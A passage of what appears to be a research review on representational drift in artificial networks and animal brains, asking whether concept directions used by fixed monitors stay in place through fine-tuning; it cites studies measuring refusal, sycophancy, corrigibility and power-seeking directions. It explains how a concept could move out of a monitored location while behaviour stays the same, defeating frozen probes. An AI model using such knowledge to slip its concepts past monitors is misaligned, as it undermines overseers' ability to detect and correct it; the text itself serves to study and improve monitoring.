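Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, observed this in larger networks. They trained an image classifier and a recurrent network on sequences of tasks and mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks, a method called replay. In the recurrent network, which learned 18 tasks, accuracy on nearly every earlier task stayed at 95% or higher. But when they compared activity patterns for one task across versions of the network, the patterns became less alike with each task learned in between, and their correlation fell to 0.59 at the widest separation.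 Developers who mix earlier data into fine-tuning to prevent forgetting could also find that a network keeps an ability while its code for that ability changes.

Si and Qin also penalised changes to the image classifier's activations for the first task. Stronger penalties reduced the drift without hurting accuracy on the first task, but they lowered accuracy on new tasks. Si and Qin caution that a better-designed penalty might lower it less.

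### The anchor term, on and off

An anchor term breaks the rotation symmetry. Among solutions that would otherwise have equal loss, it gives the lowest loss to those where the concept lies on its anchor, so training partly undoes each random shift. When the developer removes the term, these solutions have equal loss again.

After that, inertia still resists movement, because the concept moves only as far as later updates carry it. The later layers also resist, but only partly, as in the colour autoencoder. If W₁ turns by 10° and W₂ does not change, a pure sea text gives an output of (1.97, 0.52) instead of (2, 0). The loss then pushes W₁ back, but it also pushes W₂ to turn to match W₁. If a developer had frozen W₂, the loss could only push W₁ back.

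A network can keep giving the same answers while its internal code changes, as long as the weights that use the code can change too. In an experiment reported in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, the output weights continually realigned with the drifting hidden layer while the whole network kept learning, and the error stayed low. When the researchers froze the output weights and let the hidden layer drift at random without a learning signal, performance got much worse.

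A preferred direction can also be part of the architecture, where it remains after the loss changes. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) added untrained query and value biases to the attention heads of a 124-million-parameter model. Some heads learned to align meaningful classes of tokens with the query bias, or against it, which raised or lowered the attention those tokens received. The researchers did not choose which classes would align, so this is not concept placement, and they did not test whether the alignment survives later training.

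### Limits on rotation in a transformer

A transformer has much less freedom to rotate than the two-layer network, partly because its elementwise nonlinearities act on each number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) a quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The exact symmetries in an MLP's hidden layer are therefore mostly limited to reordering the neurons and, with ReLU, scaling a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down. This means an exact rotation cannot move concepts out of designated neurons, such as those used in gradient routing. Ratzon and colleagues' networks also used ReLU, but their codes still drifted. A network can have many equally good solutions without an exact rotation symmetry.

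Normalisation layers restrict rotation too. Dividing an activation by its length works the same way whatever its direction, but most of these layers then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. Rotating the activation before this step changes the result unless other parameters compensate. *Dead Directions* (2026) makes a similar point about rescaling: changing a gain leaves the function the same only if the bias and the next layer's weights change with it.

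The residual stream is the most relevant case for an anchored concept. According to *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023), an exact rotation of the stream would require the embedding, the inputs and outputs of every layer, and the final output matrix to rotate together. No single layer can rotate the stream, because part of the stream passes around the layer unchanged and would keep the old orientation.

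*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that the Adam optimizer trained a 124-million-parameter language model less well when the researchers randomly rotated the whole parameter space. The usual axes evidently suit Adam better than random ones. A concept anchored to a single coordinate, like Fraser and Wielopolski's red, might therefore move differently from one anchored at an arbitrary angle to the axes.

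Exact rotations are still possible inside attention heads. Silverstein and colleagues count 580,608 independent rotations in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, about 0.5% of the parameter count. Models that encode token positions by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates have fewer. These rotations don't change what a head adds to the residual stream, so they can displace only concepts placed inside a head.

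A single concept could still move without rotating the whole stream. If the components that write "sea" switched to an unused direction, and the components that read it switched too, the outputs would stay the same and every other concept could remain in place. This seems more likely in a transformer than a full rotation because far fewer weights would have to change. A concept's direction can therefore rotate much more than the rest of the layer, which is why control directions are a useful baseline.

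### Dimensions that later layers ignore

Activations can also change in directions that have no effect on later layers. In the three-number sea example, the difference between the averages is (3, 0, 4). Suppose later layers use only the part of each activation along (0.6, 0, 0.8). If training changes the difference to (3, 5, 4), the concept direction turns by 45°, but the averages are still 5 apart along the old direction. The old monitor therefore works as before, and suppression still removes everything that later layers use.

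However, suppression would leave (0, 5, 0), a complete copy of the distinction. Later layers currently ignore this copy, but further training could lead them to use it. Suppression would then stop working even though nothing at the original location had changed. This is one way a model could stop using a concept's original location.

*Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) models drift as random movement through dimensions like these. Its model neurons stay silent below one threshold and reach a maximum above another. Some weight changes don't alter the neurons' inputs at all. Others alter the inputs of neurons that are already silent or at their maximum, so the activity stays the same. A third kind alters the activity but not the readout, the small set of numbers that determines behaviour, and only this kind would be visible to someone recording activations. For a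 given input, the number of dimensions in which activity can change without affecting the readout is the number of responsive neurons minus the dimensions of the readout. With 100 responsive neurons and a readout of one number, that leaves 99.

How well a placed concept stays in place may therefore depend on how much the network relies on it. Moving the anchored direction without matching changes elsewhere raises the ordinary loss if later layers use that direction, but not if they ignore it. The causal test still missing for Fraser's anchored transformers would also help predict how stable the concept will be.

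### Early learning and lasting structure

One reason to expect a placed concept to stay where it is is the older idea that networks become hard to change early in training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never reached normal accuracy, even after long training on sharp pictures. The distortions in Fraser's early colour experiments, which the project's post attributes to strong connections formed at the start, look like a similar effect.

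But Achille and colleagues' main result concerns accuracy, not the location of a concept. A network that can no longer learn some new features may still be able to rearrange the ones it has. Ratzon and colleagues' networks kept changing their codes for orders of magnitude longer than they took to learn the task. Natrajan and Fitzgerald describe how drift could even cause a loss of plasticity. In their model, drift tends to lead to solutions in which more neurons are silent or at their maximum, and these neurons contribute no gradient for new learning. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe the loss of plasticity in standard networks as gradual over the course of training, rather than as a window that closes early.

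Some early structure lasts, mainly in the relations between examples. In Si and Qin's image classifier, pictures of the same class stayed clustered while the clusters moved, and the similarities between pictures were much more stable than the individual activations. The earlier layers also changed more slowly than the later ones. In Pashakhanloo's nonlinear network, which encoded positions on a ring, the hidden units changed which positions they responded to between 1.25 million and 5 million training steps, but the similarities between the network's representations of those positions stayed nearly constant.

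A rotation can move a network's activations without changing the similarities between them. If the columns of H are the activations for a set of examples, the table of similarities is HᵀH, and after a rotation R it is (RH)ᵀ(RH) = HᵀH. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* that the code of individual neurons can reorganise completely while these similarities and the network's behaviour stay the same. Texts about the sea could therefore stay close to texts about ships during later training while both groups rotated away from the anchor. A developer could use the stable similarities to find the concept again, for instance by fitting a Procrustes rotation, but a monitor fixed to the original direction would still fail.

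## Drifting codes beneath stable behaviour in the brain

Brains also undergo lasting changes in the neural activity for a task while performance stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues add that the changes must accumulate over time, which excludes fluctuations around a fixed state. To measure drift, researchers have to record the same neurons for weeks. They have found that the activity changes almost completely in some brain areas and hardly at all in others.

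### Parietal, olfactory and visual cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. Each mouse saw white or black walls at the start, ran along a stretch that looked the same on every trial, and then had to turn left or right depending on the colour it had seen. After the mice had mastered the task, the researchers recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of five of them for about a month. The task appears to depend on this area, because when the researchers used light to suppress its activity in a separate group of mice, correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance.

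On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about whether the trial was white or black. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day they could be identified. Many neurons also fired at a particular place in the maze. Over several weeks, the chance that a neuron still fired most at a similar place fell towards the level expected from randomly reshuffling the neurons. Yet the share of neurons with a preferred place stayed the same, and a decoder (the neuroscientists' equivalent of a probe) worked about equally well each day if the researchers refitted it.

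Differences in behaviour, such as how the mice ran, accounted for little of the change in neural activity. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by fitting a model that predicted each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, position, trial type and rewards on one day, then applying it to other days. After 10 to 20 days, the models still reliably predicted the activity of only about 7% of neurons.

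Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days, presenting the same four or eight odours every eight days. Within a day, the strength of a neuron's response to an odour in some trials explained 94% of the variation in other trials. This fell to 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days. The activity pattern for an odour rotated by about 1.3° a day, and a fitted curve levelled off at 89.4°, almost the 90° expected of unrelated patterns. The accuracy of a classifier that used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff fell from 74% to 33%, where chance was 25%.

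Most of these mice had no task, so Schoonover and colleagues tested behaviour separately by pairing one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept retreating from that odour throughout the experiment, although its code drifted about as fast as the codes for neutral odours. However, the researchers did not show that the retreat depended on the olfactory cortex, and they question whether this area identifies odours at all. The maze experiment is stronger evidence that codes can drift while behaviour stays stable, because suppressing the recorded area impaired performance.

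There is also evidence of drift in people. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans of eight people who looked at thousands of natural scenes over a year. For each session, they fitted a model that predicted the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from features of the image. The models predicted responses less accurately in sessions further from the one they were fitted to.

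The decline disappeared when Roth and Merriam subtracted each voxel's average response in each session. Most of the change was therefore a shift in baseline, like the shift that makes a frozen probe fail until someone resets its cut-off. Different voxels shifted in different directions, so the pattern across the visual cortex still changed. Roth and Merriam could not rule out that participants had become less alert as they got used to the scanner, so the result is weaker evidence that the neurons' code changed.

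Similarities between the patterns for different images stayed stable throughout the year, which agrees with what Si and Qin found in their artificial networks. In the olfactory cortex, however, the similarities between the patterns for different odours also drifted, and their structure changed nearly as much as if the researchers had shuffled the odour labels. Schoonover and colleagues had chosen very different odours, so there may have been little structure to preserve. A method that relies on stable similarities to find a code again could fail when the similarities drift too.

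### Stable codes

The motor cortex is the best-known case of long-term stability. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) compared a few signals shared by many neurons instead of the neurons themselves. *From monkeys to humans* explains that the recorded signals can differ between days, but a mathematical transformation brings them closer together. After this alignment, their relation to behaviour stays stable for months or even years, and a fixed decoder remains accurate. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) used a similar method with two people who imagined reaching movements, one over 1,106 days and the other over 871.

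Alignment, however, removes some of the movement that a developer would want to detect. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* applied this kind of alignment to pairs of monkeys and found matching signals. The monkeys have no neurons in common, so a match after alignment shows that the activity has a similar form, not that a code has stayed in the same neurons. Similarly, a refitted probe can show that a concept is still readable, but not that it has stayed in place.

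Other recordings showed stability without alignment. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* found that individual neurons in the motor cortex and striatum kept the same relation to movement for at least 20 days when compared within one kind of behaviour. Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022) recorded from the hippocampus, where others have found rapid drift in mice, as bats repeated almost identical flights. *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats* reports that most neurons stayed active and kept their preferred places over days and weeks, and that much of the apparent change came from small variations in the flights.

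Given the bat results, some of the drift in other animals may come from behaviour that researchers did not measure. But the amount of drift may also really differ between kinds of behaviour. Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest that highly repetitive flights may involve very little change in the synapses, the connections between neurons. They also describe studies of zebra finches in which song-controlling neurons drift during practice or after sleep but change very little when the bird performs.

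Whether a code looks stable also depends on the scale of measurement. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* trained a decoder to predict a monkey's eye movements from one session of parietal recordings. Without retraining, the decoder still performed above chance more than 100 days later in one monkey and more than 900 days later in another. Ultrasound measures patches of tissue, so neurons could exchange roles within a patch without affecting the decoder. A code may be stable at the level of a region even if no single neuron has a stable role.

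Across many studies, van der Veldt and colleagues find that drift is fastest in the hippocampus, high in association areas such as the parietal cortex, and slower in areas close to the senses or to movement. They propose that each stage adds its own drift to what it inherits from earlier stages. Smell fits this pattern. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that responses in the olfactory bulb stayed fairly stable over months, while responses in the olfactory cortex, the next stage, drift. In Si and Qin's image classifier, early layers also drifted more slowly than later ones. But the brain studies used different tasks and recording methods, so their drift rates are hard to compare directly.

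### How long a fixed readout can work

A readout is a set of weights that turns the activity of many neurons into a usable signal, such as the mouse's position in the maze. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed recordings from Driscoll's maze experiment to find out how much drift a readout could tolerate. On a single day, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity gave the mouse's position in the 4.5-metre maze with an average error of about 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance. Weights fitted on one day worked progressively worse on more distant days.

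Rule and colleagues then looked for one set of weights that worked on every day, using recordings of 101 to 146 neurons in each of four mice over 7 to 15 days. In all four, weights fitted to all the days together recovered the mouse's position and movements fairly accurately, though significantly less well than weights fitted separately to each day.

Such a readout can exist because many different sets of weights work almost equally well on any one day. If some of these sets work on both Monday and Friday, a fixed readout can use one of them. A decoder fitted only to Monday's data would probably end up with weights that work poorly on Friday, so its failure does not prove that no fixed readout could have worked on both days.

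Some drift is harmless because it falls in directions that don't affect the readout. In a population of 100 neurons, a random change has on average only 1% of its squared length along any one direction. Driscoll and colleagues therefore argue that most drift could leave the readout unaffected without any special coordination.

Rule and colleagues measured how closely the drift aligned with two kinds of directions in neural activity, on a scale where 0 is the average for random drift and 1 is perfect alignment with the strongest direction. Alignment with directions that carried information about the maze averaged 0.15, whereas random drift would exceed about 0.07 only 5% of the time. Alignment with directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial averaged 0.36. Drift therefore mainly followed existing variability, but it affected the task information more than chance would predict.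 The scores are not percentages, so we cannot use them to work out what fraction of the drift was harmless.

The fixed readout still did better on the real data than on simulated data with random drift of matched size. One possible reason is that real drift uses fewer dimensions. When Rule and colleagues confined the simulated drift to 14 to 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total, the simulation matched the readout's performance on the real data in three of the four mice. They still expect any fixed readout to fail eventually, and their analyses suggest that the code would change completely over months.

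A fixed readout can classify trials above chance for some time, even after many of its neurons stop contributing, partly because few neurons reverse their preference. Driscoll and colleagues found that neurons often gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only about 5% switched to preferring the opposite type. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a readout's score. If four fall silent, the score drops to 6, which still has the right sign and may be enough for a correct choice. If four reverse instead, the score drops to 2.

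A readout from a small set of neurons is less reliable. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode the task reasonably well on one day, but no more than 1% of neurons stayed in the top 10% throughout, and even neurons that had been reliable could stop being useful.

### Readouts that correct themselves

A readout can also last longer if its weights change along with the code. To find the smallest adjustment needed, Rule and colleagues fitted separate weights M_d for each day d while penalising changes between days. They minimised

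(1 − λ) Σ ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖²

where x_d is the mouse's actual position or movement, z_d is the neurons' activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0, each day gets its own best weights. As λ approaches 1, the solution approaches a single fixed readout. Between these extremes, changing the weights by about 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the accuracy of separate daily decoders.

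This calculation uses all the days at once, which a brain could not do. Rule and colleagues therefore also tested a simple learning rule that corrects the readout as it goes along:

new w = w + η(x − w · z)z

Here w is the readout's weight vector, x is the correct value and η is the learning rate. Suppose two neurons represent a position of 1 with activity (1, 0), and the readout's weights are also (1, 0). If the activity drifts to (0.8, 0.6), the readout gives 0.8, an error of 0.2. With η = 0.5, the rule adds 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.08, 0.06) to the weights. The readout now gives 0.9, so the error has halved to 0.1.

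On the mouse data, this rule changed the readout's weights by about 10% a day and kept it about as accurate as the best fixed readout for all the days. Under purely random drift, the same accuracy would have required changes of 93% a day. When Rule and colleagues pooled neurons from different mice into an artificial population of 1,238, the required change fell below 4% a day. A real neuron receives input from more cells than the researchers recorded, so it might need only small adjustments.

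The rule requires an error signal, which in this test came from the mouse's true position. Rule and colleagues suggest that the brain could get such signals by comparing its internal estimates with the outside world, or one area's activity with another's prediction. Their results show that such correction would be feasible, but they did not observe it in the brain.

Part of the tracking can work without knowing the right answer. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) describes a simulated network in which one rule continually estimated the few directions along which neural activity varied most. A second rule used an error signal to adjust the readout within those directions. Compared with learning in the full space, this method needed smaller weight changes and was less affected by noise in the error signal. It assumes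 that the code drifts slowly enough for the estimate to keep up. It could also miss a concept that accounts for little of the variation, because that concept might lie outside the tracked directions.

### Rival explanations of drift

The most common explanation for drift is that synapses keep changing after an animal has learned a task. Some of this change may come from continued learning, which moves the brain between equally good solutions, as in the theory of noise-driven drift in artificial networks. Synapses also form, disappear and change strength without any learning signal. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that this turnover would eventually erase memories if nothing repaired them. They propose that drift comes from both this turnover and the learning that maintains performance.

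*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* describes how one might distinguish these possibilities. If synapses change independently of experience, the code should drift at random, but if experience drives the changes, the code may drift in a direction that depends on what the animal has seen.

Random changes in synapses may be enough to explain drift in the olfactory cortex, though other mechanisms might fit the data equally well. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) simulated synapses that changed randomly, by amounts that depended on their current strength. The model reproduced the drift that Schoonover and colleagues had measured, as well as the observed distribution of synaptic strengths.

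But turnover does not always lead to much drift. According to *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, the rodent olfactory bulb receives new neurons throughout life, which constantly changes its cells and connections. Yet this is the area where odour responses stayed fairly stable over months.

Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that much of the observed drift could occur without any synaptic change. In their model, each neuron has a threshold that determines how easily it fires, and active neurons inhibit their neighbours. If one neuron becomes harder to activate, its neighbours receive less inhibition and fire more in its place. Their preferred inputs then appear to shift towards those of the quieter neuron, although no synapse has changed strength.

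Haimerl and Machens simulated this in a network of 2,592 neurons by varying the thresholds slightly from day to day. Neurons dropped in and out of the code at rates similar to those in the maze experiment, and the activity patterns became less alike over time, as in the olfactory cortex. The network's own readout stayed accurate even though its weights were fixed. A decoder fitted to one day's activity did poorly on other days, whereas one trained on many days performed almost as well as possible. A researcher's decoder can therefore fail even when the brain's own readout doesn't need to change.

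The model could also be tested against explanations based on synapses, because changes in threshold can shift a neuron's preferred input only so far, whereas random synaptic changes would eventually let it shift anywhere. The olfactory data are hard to explain by threshold changes alone, because the patterns drifted until they were almost at right angles to the original ones, and training a classifier on data from several days did not help. But Schoonover and colleagues tested the odours on only a few days, which may have been too few to find a decoder that worked across all of them.

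A change in an animal's sensory input could also look like drift. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eye movements of 14 adults who viewed some of the same images in six sessions over about three weeks. People gradually looked at different parts of the images. The researchers then dimmed the parts each person looked at less and passed the images through an artificial vision network. The network's activations became less alike as the time between sessions grew, even though its weights were fixed.

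This shows that changes in gaze can produce apparent drift, but not how much of the drift in brains they explain. The time between sessions accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in gaze differences, and Yuan and colleagues did not record any brain activity. Their explanation also seems to fit the olfactory experiment less well, since codes for familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same neurons during the same sessions.

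### Whether new learning speeds up drift

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether experience stabilises a code. Some of the conflict may come from not distinguishing what happens when an animal repeats something familiar from what happens when it learns something new.

| Where | What the animal or network experienced | Effect on the existing code |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse olfactory cortex | The same odours every day | Slower drift: 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours |
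| Mouse hippocampus | More frequent visits to the same environment | Faster drift |
| Mouse hippocampus | Visits to new environments | Slower drift |
| Mouse parietal cortex | New visual cues in a familiar maze | Faster change within a session, but no clear difference across days |
| Artificial networks | Additional tasks | Faster drift |

The olfactory figures come from Schoonover and colleagues. Daily exposure to the familiar odours slowed the drift of the codes for them. When the daily exposure stopped, those codes went back to drifting at about 1.0° a day, the same rate as for unfamiliar odours.

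Van der Veldt and colleagues describe both hippocampal results and contrast the second with work by Pashakhanloo suggesting that learning additional tasks speeds up drift in artificial networks. They caution that the mice in the new environments had no choices to make, so nobody could check whether their task performance had stayed the same. The difference may also depend on the brain area or on how similar the old and new experiences are.

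For the parietal result, Driscoll and colleagues taught two mice from the maze experiment to respond to two additional wall patterns while continuing the original task. The mice kept performing well with the old patterns. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were especially likely to have responded to the old ones recently, so new learning used much of the same population. Two mice are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the new learning on the rate of drift across days.

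Repeating old material slowed drift in one brain area and sped it up in another, so it is unclear whether replaying old data during later training would slow drift in a language model. Replay did not stop the drift in Si and Qin's networks.

### Comparing brains and trained networks

Stable behaviour does not imply a stable code. In the maze experiment, the code in a brain area that the task appears to need changed far more than one would expect from the animals' performance. Correct answers from a neural network after fine-tuning are therefore little evidence that a concept has stayed in place.

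Rates of drift measured in the brain, such as 1.3° a day, have no direct equivalent in an artificial network. A brain changes from day to day whether or not an experimenter is training the animal, whereas a finished network keeps the same parameters, and so the same concept directions, until someone trains or edits it.

Researchers who study drift try to keep the task and behaviour constant, while developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour. By van der Veldt and colleagues' definition, a change in how a model represents harmful requests would count as learning if it accompanied a change in how the model responds to them. A change in how it represents the sea could count as drift if its performance on that subject stayed the same. Concepts close to the purpose of the training may move much further than the drift experiments would predict, because the training rewards changes in how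 the model uses them.

A developer's frozen monitor is also at a disadvantage compared with a readout inside the brain, because nothing corrects the monitor as the code drifts. It is like a decoder that a neuroscientist fits on one day and uses weeks later.

In other respects, trained networks are much easier to study than brains. Neuroscientists record a small sample of neurons and can't ensure that an animal sees, smells or does exactly the same thing twice. A developer can run identical prompts through two versions of a model and record every activation, so changed inputs can't explain any differences. Once the model is in use, the developer no longer controls the prompts, and the monitor's average score can change because people start asking different kinds of questions, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

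## What supervised fine-tuning does to concept directions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually covers far fewer subjects than pretraining. A developer may train a general chat model only on maths problems while relying on a monitor for a concept that never appears in those problems. According to a theory first developed for image classifiers, the representation of such a concept should mostly stay where it is, but measurements in language models only partly support this.

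### Concepts missing from the fine-tuning data

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a linear network with a single output, v · Bx. The matrix B turns the input x into an activation, and the vector v, called the head, turns the activation into an answer. For one training example with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

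2(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. A training step therefore changes the activations of x and of inputs that overlap with x. An input orthogonal to all the training examples keeps exactly the same activation.

Suppose x holds the amounts of maths and sea in a text, B is (1, 0.5; 0, 1) and v is (1, 1). A developer trains on a pure maths text whose correct answer is 2. The table shows the effect of one training step at a learning rate of 0.1.

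| | Maths activation | Maths output | Sea activation | Sea output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| After | (1.2, 0.2) | 1.64 | (0.5, 1) | 1.6 |

The step also changed the head from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), so the network's answer about the sea changed even though a monitor for the sea would detect no change. In a deeper network, the later layers act as the head. A concept missing from the fine-tuning data could therefore stay in the same location while its effect on the answers changes.

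Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers by comparing full fine-tuning with training only the head. Full fine-tuning gave higher average accuracy on images like the training images (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on images from a different source (59.3% against 66.2%). This is expected if the new head suits only the activations that changed.

The activations fit the theory less well. On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the activations of familiar kinds of picture by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Real inputs are never at right angles to each other, since any two photographs share edges and textures, and any two English texts share grammar and common words.

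How far the activations move also depends on the head, or output layer. These classifiers started with a random head, which had to change a lot. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, the activations moved nearly 20 times less. SFT of a language model is probably closer to the second case, because the model already has a working head.

### Seven concepts after maths and code training

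Elcock and colleagues measured concept directions in four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on maths or programming problems, updating all the parameters. They compared ordinary SFT with RLVR, and also tried SFT with a KL penalty on two of the models.

The first tests covered 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, not flattering the user's opinions and following formatting instructions. The average score moved 4.96 percentage points from its starting value under SFT and 1.53 points under RLVR. Of 60 combinations of model and metric, 18 clearly shifted under SFT and 3 under RLVR. The SFT changes were about as likely to be improvements as declines.

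For the internal measurements, Elcock and colleagues chose seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept, they computed the difference between the two group averages at the last token of the prompt, then divided the length of that difference after training by its length before. Supervised fine-tuning shortened several directions. Refusal and power-seeking changed markedly, while stereotypes and coordination stayed comparatively stable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) largely preserved the lengths.

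This ratio measures how much a concept has weakened, but it cannot detect a change in the concept's direction. For example, when the sea concept turned, its difference kept a length of 5, so the ratio would be 1. The RLVR result therefore shows that the concepts kept their strength, but not whether they kept their directions. The ratio also does not account for how widely the examples scatter.

Elcock and colleagues give figures in the text for only one case, and the compression there was modest. After maths training with a weak KL penalty, the refusal ratio in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.87. If the sea concept weakened that much without changing direction, the average sea text would score 5.75 instead of 6.4, still well above the cut-off of 3.9.

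It is surprising that refusal changed at all, since lessons in maths and programming contain hardly any refusals. A plausible explanation is that the researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt, and every SFT example trains the model to begin a helpful answer right after that token. The activations there for a harmful request and a maths problem may overlap much more than their subjects would suggest, so a training step that changes one would also change the other.

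The changes in separation went along with changes in behaviour. The table gives the correlation for each concept across the trained checkpoints.

| Concept | Correlation with change in behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
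| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

Elcock and colleagues suggest that the signs may be negative because the direction encodes the absence of the behaviour or because the behavioural metric is scored in reverse. Either way, a developer who saw only that a distance had shrunk could not tell whether the behaviour had improved or worsened.

The correlations are also less conclusive than their size suggests. Judging by the interval widths, each is based on about 20 checkpoints, which are not independent because they come from only four starting models. Longer or more forceful training would tend to increase both kinds of change, so they could be correlated even if neither caused the other. Establishing a cause would require intervening on the directions.

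The checkpoints saved during training are more informative about location. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy in one of the plotted runs, got worse early in SFT and then partly recovered, even as the model's activations kept moving further from their original values. This resembles what happened when the two-layer network was trained on another task and then retrained on the original one, where retraining could repair the answers without reversing the rotation. A behaviour's recovery late in fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that an old monitor is reliable again.

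Other behaviours never recovered. The same Qwen model's score for following instructions had fallen by 7.39 points at the first checkpoint of its maths training and by 11.83 at the last. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem, because much of the change happens before the model has learned the task.

Adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced the changes. The following figures cover 112 detailed scores for two of the models.

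| KL coefficient β | Average change in behaviour | Scores that clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The distances between the averages also recovered, with the refusal ratio rising from 0.87 to 0.92 at higher values of β. This is some evidence that keeping the outputs steady also keeps part of the internal code steady, although the penalty cannot prevent rotations that leave the outputs unchanged. The penalty also reversed some improvements.

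RLVR's smaller effect has several possible causes. In the maths runs, it used a quarter of SFT's learning rate and fewer than half as many steps, and it included a small KL penalty. In the programming runs, it used half of SFT's learning rate and again fewer than half as many steps. Elcock and colleagues matched the amount of training data but not the size of the updates, and they ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

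### Robot policies that improve as their structure erodes

A robot policy called π₀ illustrates that success on familiar tasks may reveal little about a model's internal representations. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tune it to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed π₀ through 30,000 steps of fine-tuning on simulated household tasks.

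At the start and after every 5,000 steps, they took the activations in layer 10 of 18 that π₀ used to produce actions. They trained small networks to match these activations with a separate language model's encodings of the written instructions, then tested the networks on tasks left out of this training. If the activations for "put the bowl on the plate" still reflect the instruction's meaning, the networks should be able to pick that instruction out from the alternatives.

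Before fine-tuning, the match was correct 62.74% of the time. During fine-tuning, this accuracy dropped sharply, partly recovered and then fell again. Success on the familiar tasks rose almost continuously, while success on altered versions rose and then fell, much as matching accuracy did after its initial drop. Across six checkpoints, the rank correlation between matching accuracy and success on the altered tasks was 0.943, so the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours.

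Because Xu and colleagues trained new matching networks at every checkpoint, a simple rotation would not have lowered the accuracy. The drop therefore suggests that the structure was lost, or at least that it no longer carried over to new tasks. They suggest that the policy learned shortcuts, which worked on the familiar test tasks because those were nearly identical to the training tasks. Six checkpoints are too few to establish that the loss of structure caused the later failures, but a developer who tested only the familiar tasks would have seen steady improvement.

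### How many features persist

The language model study covered only seven concepts, which researchers chose in advance. To measure how much of the model's full representation survives, other researchers break the activations into thousands of features and follow each one. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version of the model and matching their features can greatly overstate the change. In one test, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model from different random starting points, and only 30% of the features matched. A developer who compared separately trained autoencoders before and after SFT might therefore conclude that most features had disappeared, even if the model had not changed.

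A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the versions at once. It reconstructs the activation in version m as

h_m(x) ≈ Σ f_k(x) d_k,m + b_m

where f_k(x) is the strength of feature k for input x, shared by all versions, d_k,m is the feature's direction in version m, and b_m is a constant. If the direction has a length near zero in one version, the feature is absent there. If the directions in two versions have similar lengths but point differently, the feature has turned. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adopts a crosscoder for this reason, to follow features of a language model's output matrix through pretraining.

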